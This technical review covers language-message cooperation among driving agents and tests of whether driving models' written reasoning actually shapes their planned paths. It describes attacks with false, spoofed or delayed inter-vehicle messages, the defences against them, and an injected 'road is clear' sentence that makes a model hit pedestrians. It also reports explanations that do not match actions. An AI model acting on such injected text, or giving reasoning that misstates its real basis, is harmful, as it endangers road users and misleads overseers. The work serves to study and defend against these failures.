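The example also shows how a car's stated intention can become outdated. A LangCoop car writes its packet from its own observations before combining it with the packets it receives, so the follower's packet presumably still contained the intention to continue, even though the car then slowed.

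### CoopReflect: reviewing a failed drive together

LangCoop uses models with no prior experience of communicating with other drivers. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopReflect* that such models coordinate poorly, so they had the models learn from their failures. To do this, they built TalkingVehiclesGym, a CARLA-based simulator with six situations in which a message could prevent a collision or a delay.

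A program gives each agent an accurate text description of what its car's sensors could detect. Every half second of simulated time, the agent reasons about this description and recent messages, then outputs a command, such as "stop" or "go", and a message that the other cars receive at the next step.

If a drive fails because the agents cooperated badly, they hold a debriefing:

1. Each agent reviews four moments from its own record of the drive, along with feedback such as which vehicles collided and when.
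2. One agent proposes a strategy for everyone, including who should send what and how the others should respond.
3. The other agents comment on the strategy and revise it.
4. Each agent writes a summary for its own role, which becomes part of its prompt on the next drive.

The choice of moments favours those close to the failure. In a drive that ends in a collision, the chance of picking a moment is proportional to

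weight = 1 + 2*a* + 5 × max(2 − *t*, 0) + 10*c*

where *a* is 1 if other agents are present, *t* is the time to the collision in seconds, and *c* is 1 if the agent's action contributed to it. (Further terms apply if cars get stuck.) Half a second before a collision that the agent helped to cause, the weight is 1 + 2 + 7.5 + 10 = 20.5. Five seconds earlier, with other agents present but no contributing action, it is 3. The agents could therefore overlook an early misleading message if the collision came much later.

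The table gives success rates, in per cent, in the accident-prone versions of the six situations. In the first three, another vehicle can see something that the car cannot. In the last three, the cars have to agree on who yields. "Reflection" means that each agent learned from its own record, without a joint debriefing.

| Situation | Untrained, silent | Untrained, messages | Reflection, silent | Reflection, messages | Debriefing, messages |
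|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a stopped truck | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 94.4 |
| Cross as another car runs a red light | 6.7 | 38.9 | 5.6 | 47.8 | 93.3 |
| Turn left past a line of trucks | 6.7 | 14.4 | 23.3 | 47.8 | 92.2 |
| Pass a truck by agreement with an oncoming car | 7.2 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 95.6 |
| Merge onto a highway | 0.0 | 32.8 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Leave a highway | 66.1 | 46.7 | 67.2 | 45.6 | 81.1 |

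Messages helped most clearly where they could supply missing information. On the highway, the agents that learned by reflection did worse with messages than without, though their results varied widely between training runs. Cui and colleagues suspect that poorly learned messages added noise.

CoopReflect was never run without messages, so the last column can't show how much of its success came from them. The agents also learned when to wait and when to go, which might have helped without any communication. Blanking the trained agents' messages would have separated the two effects.

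The three situations with hidden traffic allow a rough comparison between CoopReflect and Coopernaut, whose cars share learned lidar features. Coopernaut succeeded in 90.5%, 80.7% and 80.7% of drives, somewhat less often than CoopReflect. However, Coopernaut had to interpret lidar data, while the language agents received accurate descriptions from the simulator. The results show that short sentences can carry enough information for these tasks, but not that they are better than features.

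The learned strategies are in plain English, so a person can read and edit them. In one training run, the stopped truck learned to send "hold" when the gap in traffic was too small and "go" when it was safe. The overtaking car was also supposed to check with its own sensors. Cui and colleagues note that the models had trouble understanding longer messages and ended up using short codes like these. A bystander can understand "hold" but can't tell from it what the truck detected.

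Each decision took about 10 seconds of real time, while the simulation waited. Cui and colleagues cut this to under half a second by training a much smaller model to imitate the successful drives. This model outputs commands and messages without reasoning text. In a version of the truck situation where passing was safe, it completed the task in only 14.4% of drives because it was too cautious.

### Whether a message is true, used and sincere

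Suppose the oncoming car sends the packet about the cyclist, and the car behind the truck waits. Three separate tests apply to that exchange:

| Property | Meaning here | Test |
|---|---|---|
| True | The cyclist is where the message places them | Compare the message with the simulator's record or with independent sensors |
| Used | The message affected the receiving car's decision to wait | Change the message to "no one behind the truck", keep all other inputs, and rerun the receiver |
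| Sincere | The sending car really planned to slow down | Compare the stated intention with the sender's plan at that moment, then change the scene so that the plan changes, and check whether the message changes too |

A message can pass one test and fail another. For example, it may give the cyclist's position correctly, but the receiving car may be waiting only because the truck blocks its lane. Or the message may match the sender's actual plan but be wrong about the cyclist.

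None of the groups systematically tested sincerity. Cui and colleagues came closest. They compared CoopReflect with a version of AgentsCoDriver's approach and noticed that this version often improved the driving, but its messages did not always match the cars' actions. They don't report how often the two differed. Even a full count would only show whether messages and actions were consistent. It would wrongly count a car as insincere if the car changed its plan after receiving new information, so the test needs the car's plan at the time it sent the message.

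The design of the system affects what such a test could find. In LangCoop, the sender's stated intention is an input to its driving decision, so editing that sentence and rerunning the sender would show whether the decision depends on it. In AgentsCoDriver, the message comes after the decision and can't have influenced it. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, says that language messages make intentions easier to inspect, but that real use still requires safety checks and a firm link between the language and the vehicle's controller.

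There is more evidence on whether receivers use messages. Cui and colleagues found that untrained agents received sensible messages but failed to respond with suitable commands. AgentsCoDriver and LangCoop both drove better with messages than without, but removing a message also shortens the model's input, and that alone can affect its answer.

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to LangCoop, tested whether messages without content also improve driving by replacing real messages with strings of meaningless characters, such as rows of dots. The driving score was 34.72 with no messages, 35.24 with 1,024 meaningless characters, 40.02 with 4,096, and 55.94 with real messages. The longest strings produced about a quarter of the gain from real messages. Gao and colleagues suggest that a longer input gives the model more computation before it answers. This effect was probably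 smaller in LangCoop, where each car received a single packet of about 1.8 KB.

SafeCoop also provides the best evidence that receivers use the content of messages. When the messages were false, the score fell to 30.31, below the score for driving alone. If only the length of the input mattered, false messages should have helped. These scores are averages over whole drives, though, and none of the papers reports changing one statement in one message and rerunning the same decision.

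### What false, late and missing messages do

The SafeCoop experiments use 32 CARLA scenarios, each with four cars running LangCoop agents. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48. The defence in the last column is a set of checks that discards suspicious messages.

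| Messages | Score | Route completed (%) | Pedestrians hit per km | Vehicles hit per km | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.94 | 72.07 | 0.37 | 0.51 | Not reported |
| None | 34.72 | 55.71 | 0.65 | 1.04 | Not applicable |
| Some missing | 39.60 | 58.02 | 0.88 | 1.49 | Not applicable |
| Late or repeated | 42.30 | 58.08 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 46.26 |
| False | 30.31 | 42.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 51.27 |
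| False, with invented extra senders | 35.13 | 49.32 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 52.62 |

False messages caused harm mainly by keeping cars from finishing their routes. The cars hit other vehicles about as often per kilometre as with unaltered messages. Cars that received only some of the messages scored higher than cars that received none, but they hit more vehicles and pedestrians per kilometre. One possible reason is that a model treats unreported hazards as absent, much as a driving model might misread an empty detector result.

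Before a receiver can check a message, it has to convert directions. The oncoming car's "left" is the waiting car's right. SafeCoop has a language model extract the object's distance and angle from the sentence, after which ordinary geometry moves the object into the receiver's coordinates:

*p*(receiver) = *R* × *p*(sender) + *t*

*R* rotates the position to match the receiver's heading, and *t* is the sender's position relative to the receiver. Suppose the oncoming car is 45 metres ahead of the waiting car and 3 metres to its left. The message places the cyclist 12 metres ahead of the sender and 4 metres to its left, or (12, 4). Because the cars face each other, the rotation reverses both signs, and the result is (−12, −4) + (45, 3) = (33, −1). The cyclist is 33 metres ahead of the waiting car and 1 metre to its right.

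A language model then turns this back into a sentence. If the sender wrote only "nearby", the system substitutes a guess of 4 or 5 metres with low confidence. The receiver's model therefore reads a different sentence from the one the sender wrote, so an inspector needs both versions.

Three agents in the receiving car then rate each sender from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more suspicion:

- The *firewall* reads the message for harmful content or signs of bad intent.
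- The *perception check* compares the converted message with the receiver's own front camera image.
- The *consensus check* compares the message with those from other cars, with the receiver's own description and with the sender's previous message.

If the average exceeds 2.5, the receiver ignores the sender. The perception check is weakest where a message is most valuable, because the camera can't confirm or refute a report about something behind a truck. To use invented scores, a false report that nobody is there might score 2, 1 and 2, averaging 1.67, and be accepted. A true but alarming warning about the cyclist might score 3, 3 and 2, averaging 2.67, and be discarded. It might help if senders stated how sure they were. *UNCAP* (2025) describes a system in which cars exchange language messages and take uncertainty in perception into account when planning.

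The defence raised the score under false messages by 21 points, or 69%. The resulting score was well above the score for driving alone, so the cars must still have been benefiting from the messages that got through. The score rose by only 4 points under late messages, which were harder to handle because their content had been correct a few seconds earlier. The system also identified bad senders less accurately when messages were late. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged senders that were bad with the share of bad senders that were flagged, was 33% for late messages and 62% for false ones.

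Most of the protection against false messages and invented senders came from the firewall, a model that judged whether a message looked harmful without comparing it with the road. The firewall alone raised the score from 35.13 to 49.29. Adding the perception check, which compared messages with the camera, raised it to 51.78, and adding the consensus check raised it to 52.62. The false messages included invented emergencies, so a firewall that is good at rejecting them might also reject warnings of real emergencies. Gao and colleagues report no driving results for the defence when all messages are unaltered, which would help to show how often it discards good warnings.

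The checks took 0.98 seconds on average with GPT-4.1, although Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash was faster, at 0.74 seconds, and better at finding bad senders, with an F1 of 75%. The simulator waits for every model to finish, so the delay doesn't affect the driving scores. At 30 km/h, a real car would travel about 8 metres while GPT-4.1 checked the warning about the cyclist.

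## Editing the reasoning of Alpamayo, AutoVLA and ORION to see whether the car's path changes

Alpamayo, AutoVLA and ORION are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Each is a single model that calls no external tools and exchanges no messages with other agents. This report includes them because they have been used in the most direct tests of whether reasoning text affects the trajectory. Researchers rewrote the reasoning, kept the camera images the same and measured how far the trajectory moved. All the tests used recorded drives or the CARLA simulator.

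Published conclusions differ sharply, even about the same model. For Alpamayo-1.5, one group found that the reasoning text had a strong causal effect on the car's path, another found a weak effect, and a third found none.

### How the text reaches the path

AutoVLA generates its reasoning and the car's path as one sequence of tokens. The reasoning comes first, in tokens that are words or parts of words, followed by tokens that represent small pieces of motion. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the reasoning is part of the input for generating the path.

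Alpamayo has two parts, a vision-language model and an action expert. The vision-language model takes in the camera images and writes one sentence, such as "Slow down because a cyclist may come out from behind the truck". The action expert then refines random noise into 64 waypoints covering 6.4 seconds, using the activations that the vision-language model stored for the images and the sentence.

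ORION writes a description of the scene, a list of the important objects and a driving decision with reasons, as Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLADriveBench*. Its language model then processes the images and all three answers together and condenses them into a list of numbers. Another network generates the path from these numbers and never receives the words. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless claim in *ORION* that the planned path follows the reasoning, and they support this with example scenes.

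### Five edits and a paraphrase

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST (2026) tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. In each scene, they let the model write its reasoning, replaced it with an edited version, and generated a new path from the same images, motion history and random seed. They left out OmniDrive, another vision-language-action model, because its planning module doesn't receive the reasoning.

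The table shows their edits applied to an invented sentence from the scene with the stopped truck: "Slow down because a cyclist may come out from behind the truck."

| Edit | What the model has in place of its own text |
|---|---|
| Rewrite (a language model changes the decision) | "Speed up because the road beyond the truck is clear." |
| Negation (a fixed template denies the decision) | "The path is clear, so there is no need to slow down." |
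| Swap (a decision from another scene) | "Turn right to follow the route." |
| Filler | A row of dots with the same number of tokens |
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Paraphrase, as a control | "Reduce speed, since a cyclist could emerge from behind the truck." |

The edits that change the decision replace the whole sentence in Alpamayo, the part that states the action and its reason in AutoVLA, and the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION. If ORION's recommendation stayed in place, the model received contradictory text, which would weaken the edit.

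A path can move just because the wording has changed. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the response to the paraphrase, scene by scene:

effect = ADE(path after edit, original path) − ADE(path after paraphrase, original path)

If a rewrite moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase of the same sentence moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. (These numbers are invented.)

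The effect of editing each model's reasoning was also compared with how far its path moved when its cameras were blanked. For Alpamayo-1.5, that distance was 3.28 metres. A rewritten decision moved the path 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is 19.5% of that distance.

Blanking the cameras removes all visual input, including the lanes and traffic, while a rewrite changes only one sentence, which the images may still contradict. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that the text supplies a fifth of the decision.

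### Missing text and changed meaning

DriveLM provided 799 scenes drawn from nuScenes, and PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of recorded drives, provided 349. The table gives the mean effects in metres.

| Model and data | Rewrite | Negation | Swap | Filler | Deletion | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.393 | 0.450 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.440 | 0.667 | 2.58 |
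| ORION, DriveLM | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.194 | 0.178 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.219 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 0.098 | 0.005 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA reacts more to missing text than to changed meaning. On both datasets, deleting its reasoning moved the path more than twice as far as reversing the decision in it did. The meaning still matters somewhat, since reversing the decision had 8% to 10% of the effect of blanking the cameras. In ORION, reversing the decision moved the path slightly less than paraphrasing the reasoning did, so the reversal had no detectable effect.

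Alpamayo-R1's results are harder to interpret because a rewrite of its reasoning moved the path by 0.483 metres and a negation moved it by only 0.101 metres, although both edits change the decision. If the path depended only on the meaning of the reasoning, the two distances should be closer. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model whose path moved substantially under all three edits that changed the decision.

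Yet deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. A false sentence can evidently divert the path, but the model plans much the same path without any reasoning as with its own, so the reasoning can influence the path without being necessary for it. In the truck scene, the model might slow for the cyclist whether or not it wrote about the cyclist.

The measure also ignores direction, because ADE records only how far a path moves. If a paraphrase, which should not change the path, shifts it half a metre to the left, and a rewrite that calls for braking shortens it by half a metre, the difference between the two effects is zero, even though the rewrite had the effect its words called for. The measure can also show a large effect when the path moves in a direction unrelated to the words. Measuring the change in the direction that the edit calls for would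 avoid both problems.

### Erasing an object from the images

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene and let the models write new reasoning. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view that showed it. An image editor filled in the background and removed shadows and reflections. People who compared three editors rated this one 4.61 out of 5 on average. The final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. DriveAgent-R1's developers removed whole images instead, which can't show how the model used any particular object.

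The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the erased object. This is good evidence that the text depends on the images, but a program that only captioned the scene would pass the same test. The planned path didn't always match the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues found other such mismatches but don't report how many.

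### Stated left, driven right

Another check doesn't require editing the reasoning. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes where the model's reasoning stated a move to the left or right, and looked at whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting line.

| Model and data | Text and path agree | Median sideways gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
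| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Taken at face value, a coin toss would predict Alpamayo's direction about as well as its own text. But the endpoint is a poor measure for small manoeuvres. It uses the car's own frame, in which "sideways" means to the left or right of a straight line from the car's nose. On a curve of radius *R*, a car that keeps perfectly to its lane for a distance *d* ends up roughly

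*d*² / (2*R*)

to one side of that line. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 89 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 2 kilometres, which a driver would barely notice, it ends up 89² / 4,000, or about 2 metres, to the side. If the road bends to the right and the car correctly nudges half a metre to the left, its endpoint is still 1.5 metres to the right, and the check counts a contradiction.

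Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) also point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, and they built a lane-aware monitor to deal with this. A nudge is also temporary. If a car moves left around an obstacle, as stated in its reasoning, and returns to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds, the endpoint of its path doesn't show the move.

These problems affect Alpamayo more than AutoVLA if Alpamayo's stated moves are mostly nudges, as in the published examples, and AutoVLA's are mostly turns. The 7.06-metre gap suggests that many of AutoVLA's moves were turns or other large changes of direction. Yu and colleagues report that people judged Alpamayo-1.5's path to match its text in 74 of 100 cases where the text itself was sound. Those cases include braking and lane keeping as well as sideways moves, so the 74% isn't directly comparable with the 46%.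 Still, the 46% probably understates how often Alpamayo-1.5 does what it writes.

### Agreement and influence come apart

AutoVLA's text and path nearly always agree on the direction, but replacing its written decision with one from another scene moves the path by only 0.012 metres on DriveLM. One likely reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and plan a left turn without using what it wrote.

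The text can also influence the path without matching it. Suppose the word "left" always moves Alpamayo's path 60 centimetres to the left, while a bend in the road carries the car 2 metres to the right. The text has a repeatable effect, but the path still ends to the right every time.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found a similar split for speed. They checked whether the intention stated in the text (speed up, hold speed or slow down) matched the speed in the planned path. ORION's text and plan agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo-1.5, agreement fell to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. They explain that Alpamayo brakes early, so it is often already crawling while its text still includes an instruction to slow down. The two models ran with different controllers, so the comparison isn't quite even.

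*Breaking the Chain*, a study of language models that produce an intermediate structure before a decision, gives a way to combine the two kinds of test. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) defines agreement over *N* cases as

*F* = (number of cases in which the decision is the one the structure implies) / *N*

and requires the decision to match again after someone has edited the structure. A driving model would pass if it slowed when its own text ordered slowing, and stopped slowing when a tester changed the text to "keep speed". AutoVLA does well on the unedited half of this test, at least for left and right, but the small effects of the edits make it unlikely to pass the other half.

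### ORION and the word "depicts"

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of ORION and both Alpamayo versions in CARLA while the car drove along an empty road. Unlike Manalu and colleagues, they measured whether the planned path became longer or shorter, so they could tell whether the car's response matched the new reasoning.

ORION did not. The table gives the average change in how far ahead its path reached after three seconds. A negative number means the car planned to go more slowly.

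| Text placed in ORION's three answers | Change (m) |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.187 |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.220 |
| Text that ORION had written at a moment when it braked | −0.426 |
| The same words in random order | −0.417 |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.818 |
| The word "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.716 |

The text from the moment of braking was advice to maintain speed. With the pedestrian text in place for the whole drive, the car averaged 8.17 metres per second, compared with 6.45 with its own reasoning. The text therefore affects ORION's path, but not through its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from arbitrary patterns in ORION's training data.

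The ORION result shows that a paraphrase alone is not enough of a control. A tester who compared only the braking text with ORION's usual text would have found a large effect and might have concluded that ORION follows its reasoning. Shuffling the words showed that this conclusion would have been a mistake.

The two groups used different edits and scenes but reached the same conclusion about ORION. ORION learned to drive from CARLA data, so an unfamiliar setting can't explain the result. Its text is therefore poor evidence of why it drives as it does, even when the text closely matches the path.

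### Alpamayo-1.5 on an empty road and in front of a pedestrian

Alpamayo-1.5's planned path changed with the meaning of the inserted sentence. On the empty city road, an order to stop for a pedestrian shortened the path by 0.346 metres at two seconds, and a sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.391 metres. An order to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues reinserted the model's own sentence by the same method, the path didn't change at all.

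These small distances add up when the car carries out the plan, because at each step it starts from the lower speed that the previous step produced and receives the order to stop again. After 5.9 seconds in closed loop, the car given the sentence about a stationary car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The order to accelerate made no clear difference in that test.

In a harsher test, Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the simulated road and kept telling the model that the road was clear. Without this text, the car always stopped.

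| Obstacle | Result with "the road is clear" |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | Hit the pedestrian in 4 of 4 runs |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | Hit the pedestrian in 3 of 4 runs |
| Stopped car filling the lane | Stopped as before |

Each pedestrian position had four runs, so the difference between the two could easily be chance. The contrast with the stopped car is much clearer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text has more influence when the obstacle is less visually prominent. If they are right, a false sentence in the truck scene probably would not make the car drive into the truck, but it might make it pull out in front of the half-hidden cyclist.

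The results also show that faithful reasoning carries a risk, because when the text influences the path, an error in the text can cause a crash. A model whose path doesn't depend on its text avoids this risk, but its explanations are of little use to an investigator.

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simulated images probably weaken its vision and so exaggerate the influence of the text. On a quiet suburban road, its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four runs. When the model was given the order to accelerate, the car completed the route every time. Nguyen and colleagues expect the direction of the effects to hold on real images, but not their size.

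### No effect in one scene

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models understand which things in a scene matter. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes and sorts visible things by their effect on the car. In a version of the truck scene, the truck would be "active", because the car would behave differently without it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb would be "dormant", because they would affect the car if they stepped into the road. A car parked well off the road would be a "distractor".

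Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing. Chembu and colleagues paired it with Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, because the two share a language backbone. Cosmos-Reason-2 answered 70.6% correctly. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may have lowered Alpamayo-1.5's score because it was built to write one sentence and a path. Across all 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path error (−0.1).

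That correlation shows that models which answer well don't necessarily drive well, but not whether a particular model's reasoning influences its own path. To test this, Chembu and colleagues took one nuScenes scene, replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible behaviour, and hid different parts of its input. The model's path stayed the same every time.

They call this an existence proof, and it shows at most that the text has no influence in some scenes. A result of exactly no change also needs a positive control, which is a text already known to change the path. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the new text reached the action expert but had no effect, or never reached it.

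### Fog, noise and changed explanations

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) degraded the camera images given to Alpamayo-R1 instead of editing its reasoning. Both researchers work at NVIDIA, which developed the model. They applied four levels of noise, two levels of fog and two changes in brightness to 1,996 recorded scenes. After each change, the model wrote a new explanation and planned a new path.

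The explanation stayed word for word the same in 10,525 cases and changed in 5,443. The path deviated by an average of 4.13 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.82 metres, 5.3 times as much, when it changed.

These distances are not averages per waypoint and so can't be compared with the ADE figures. The formula treats the whole path as one long list of numbers and takes

deviation = √(*d₁*² + *d₂*² + … + *d₆₄*²)

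If every waypoint moves by the same distance *d*, the deviation is 8*d*. A deviation of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to about 2.7 metres per waypoint, and 4.1 metres to about 0.5 metres.

The obvious explanation for the ratio is that bad images disrupt both outputs. If fog hides the car ahead, the model stops mentioning that car in its sentence and stops planning a path that slows for it, whether or not the sentence influences the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves describe the link as correlational.

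Random numbers may also affect the path. Alpamayo uses them to choose its words and to start its path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, but a longer or shorter sentence can use a different number of them. If the words and the path draw on the same sequence of random numbers, a changed sentence would give the path a different random start, and the path would differ for a reason unrelated to the images or the sentence's meaning.

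A correlation can still be useful as an alarm. With deviations above 5 metres counted as unsafe, a changed explanation caught 64.7% of the unsafe cases and raised a false alarm in 10.2% of the others. The alarm worked worst under the heaviest noise, where the ratio between the two groups was 2.7, compared with 12.8 under the mildest. It also requires a clean copy of the same images for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have.

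### Models that never learned to write reasons

Testers can also remove the reasoning during training, as Song, Huai and colleagues did in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). Manalu and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier study. Song's team trained its own driving models with and without chains of thought, images and textual priors (information the model receives as text). Planning could remain strong without reasoning or images, but it got worse without the textual priors. The team therefore proposed the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, in which the reasoning is a by-product of the model and doesn't cause the plan.

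The result is consistent with DriveAgent-R1, which kept most of its accuracy without images. But a model that never learned to reason may find another way to plan, so the result doesn't show that a model trained to reason ignores its reasoning. To test that, someone has to edit the reasoning text of a single trained model and see whether the car's path changes.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj came closer by cutting off Alpamayo-R1's reasoning after a single token and comparing its paths with the recorded drives. On clean images, the ADE rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. Over all conditions, the ADE was 11.8% lower with reasoning than without, with the largest gains in lane changes. This suggests that writing the sentence helps R1 somewhat, but it doesn't show that the sentence's meaning helps. R1 learned to plan with a sentence in place, so it may do worse simply because the sentence is missing. Priyadershi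 and Frtunikj suggest meaningless text of the same length as a further control. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, such filler moved R1's path much less than deletion did, which supports that explanation.

### What explains the disagreement

| Study | Alpamayo version | Scenes | What changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | R1 and 1.5 | 349 real drives | Text | Open loop | Up to 0.64 m more than a paraphrase |
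| Nguyen and colleagues | R1 and 1.5 | CARLA | Text | Open and closed loop | 1.5 brakes when told to, and R1 responds weakly |
| Chembu and colleagues | 1.5 | One nuScenes scene | Text, with some inputs hidden | Open loop | No change |
| Priyadershi and Frtunikj | R1 | 1,996 real drives | Camera images | Open loop | 5.3 times the deviation when the text changes |

The sensor study doesn't conflict with the others, because it measured whether text and path change together. Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found that Alpamayo-1.5's path responds to the meaning of its text, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because blanking the cameras affects the path about five times as much, while Nguyen and colleagues call it strong because a false sentence makes the car brake hard on an empty road. Three conditions would each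 make the effect larger in CARLA: closed-loop driving lets small changes accumulate, the simulated images probably weaken the model's vision, and an empty road contains little that could outweigh a false sentence.

The null result is also compatible with the other results. If the text matters less when the images leave little doubt, some scenes will show no effect, and testing a single scene isn't enough to tell how common they are. The evidence suggests that the text does influence the car's path in Alpamayo-1.5, by an amount that varies from scene to scene. The model's explanations may therefore reflect part of the cause of some decisions but not of others. Testing Nguyen and colleagues' braking texts on NVIDIA's recorded drives would show how much of the effect remains on familiar images.

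### Which Alpamayo-R1 had reinforcement learning

Both groups that tested Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 found that 1.5 responds more consistently to its reasoning text. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effects in R1 as three to five times weaker, although the figures they report for the two braking texts show a six- to eightfold difference. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA used in Alpamayo-1.5 to reward agreement between reasoning and action.

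Papers differ on whether R1 had this training too. Manalu and colleagues write that R1 learned only by imitation, and Nguyen and colleagues also assume that it had no reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues write that it did, citing NVIDIA's paper about the model. Both accounts could be correct if NVIDIA's paper describes a method with reinforcement learning but the weights released as R1 come from an earlier stage. Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both ran the released weights, while Yu and colleagues tested only Alpamayo-1.5. This is the most likely explanation, but NVIDIA would have to confirm it for the released files.

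Comparing R1 with 1.5 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, even if R1 had none. Manalu and colleagues write that the two versions differ only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues report that 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and was trained on more data. A fair test would compare two versions that are identical up to the reinforcement learning stage.

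### The same edits on a tool result or a message

In a pipeline, the text to edit may come from a collision checker or another car instead of the model itself. The edits carry over, with the wording here again invented:

| Edit | Collision checker's result | Message from the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Conflict with cyclist at 4 seconds" | "Cyclist crossing at the stopped truck" |
| Paraphrase | "Cyclist in the path, 4 seconds from now" | "Someone on a bicycle is crossing where the truck has stopped" |
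| Rewrite | "No conflict" | "Nobody is crossing at the stopped truck" |
| Swap | "Conflict with bus at 2 seconds" | "Van reversing out of a driveway" |
| Filler | A row of dots | A row of dots |
| Deletion | No result | No message |

Deleting the checker's output needs more care than deleting reasoning text, because a model that treats missing output as "no hazard" will react as if the output had been rewritten to "no hazard". A tester could distinguish the two cases by returning an explicit error, such as "checker unavailable", instead of nothing.

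A tool result also comes earlier than the sentence that Manalu and colleagues edited, so the model usually writes more text after it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method for this situation in language-model agents generally, which changes one reasoning step and reruns the agent from there to generate all the later steps again. As in the red and green light test proposed for DriveAgent-R1, rerunning the later steps measures the total effect of the tool result, while keeping the old ones measures only its direct effect. With several agents, every agent that received the changed message has to run again, as does every agent that received their replies.

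The paraphrase control makes sense only where a language model reads the result. If ordinary code reads it, "Cyclist in the path, 4 seconds from now" may cause an error because the code requires a fixed format. In that case, the tester can change the value but not the format. For example, a rule that discards any path with a conflict within 5 seconds should reject a conflict at 4 seconds and accept one at 6. A single failure on either side of the limit shows that the rule doesn't work as described.

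## Pinocchio and DriveAlignBench: checking each step of the reasoning against the scene and the path

An outsider with only the traces and camera images could look for contradictions within the traces of thousands of recorded decisions, whereas editing a model's text and rerunning it requires access to the model. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a model named Pinocchio to find such contradictions and used it to train a driving planner. Yu and colleagues built monitors that compare a car's stated manoeuvre with its planned path. Both groups worked with recorded drives or simulations, and neither used its checks to control a car.

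### Five pairs in one trace

Foutter and colleagues trained a VLA planner that uses the camera view and the car's own motion to produce, in a fixed order, a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, a meta-action, and 24 waypoints covering six seconds. The meta-action has a speed part, such as "yield", and a steering part, such as "lane keeping". Pinocchio compares five pairs of items. The failures in the table are invented for the scene with the stopped truck.

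| Pair | What a failure could look like |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The description calls the road empty |
| Scene description and justification | The description mentions only a truck, but the justification cites a red light |
| Justification and meta-action | "Wait for the cyclist" leads to "pass, lane change left" |
| Meta-action and trajectory | "Yield" leads to waypoints that get further apart |
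| Justification and trajectory | "Stop well short of the truck" leads to a path that slows a little and rolls on |

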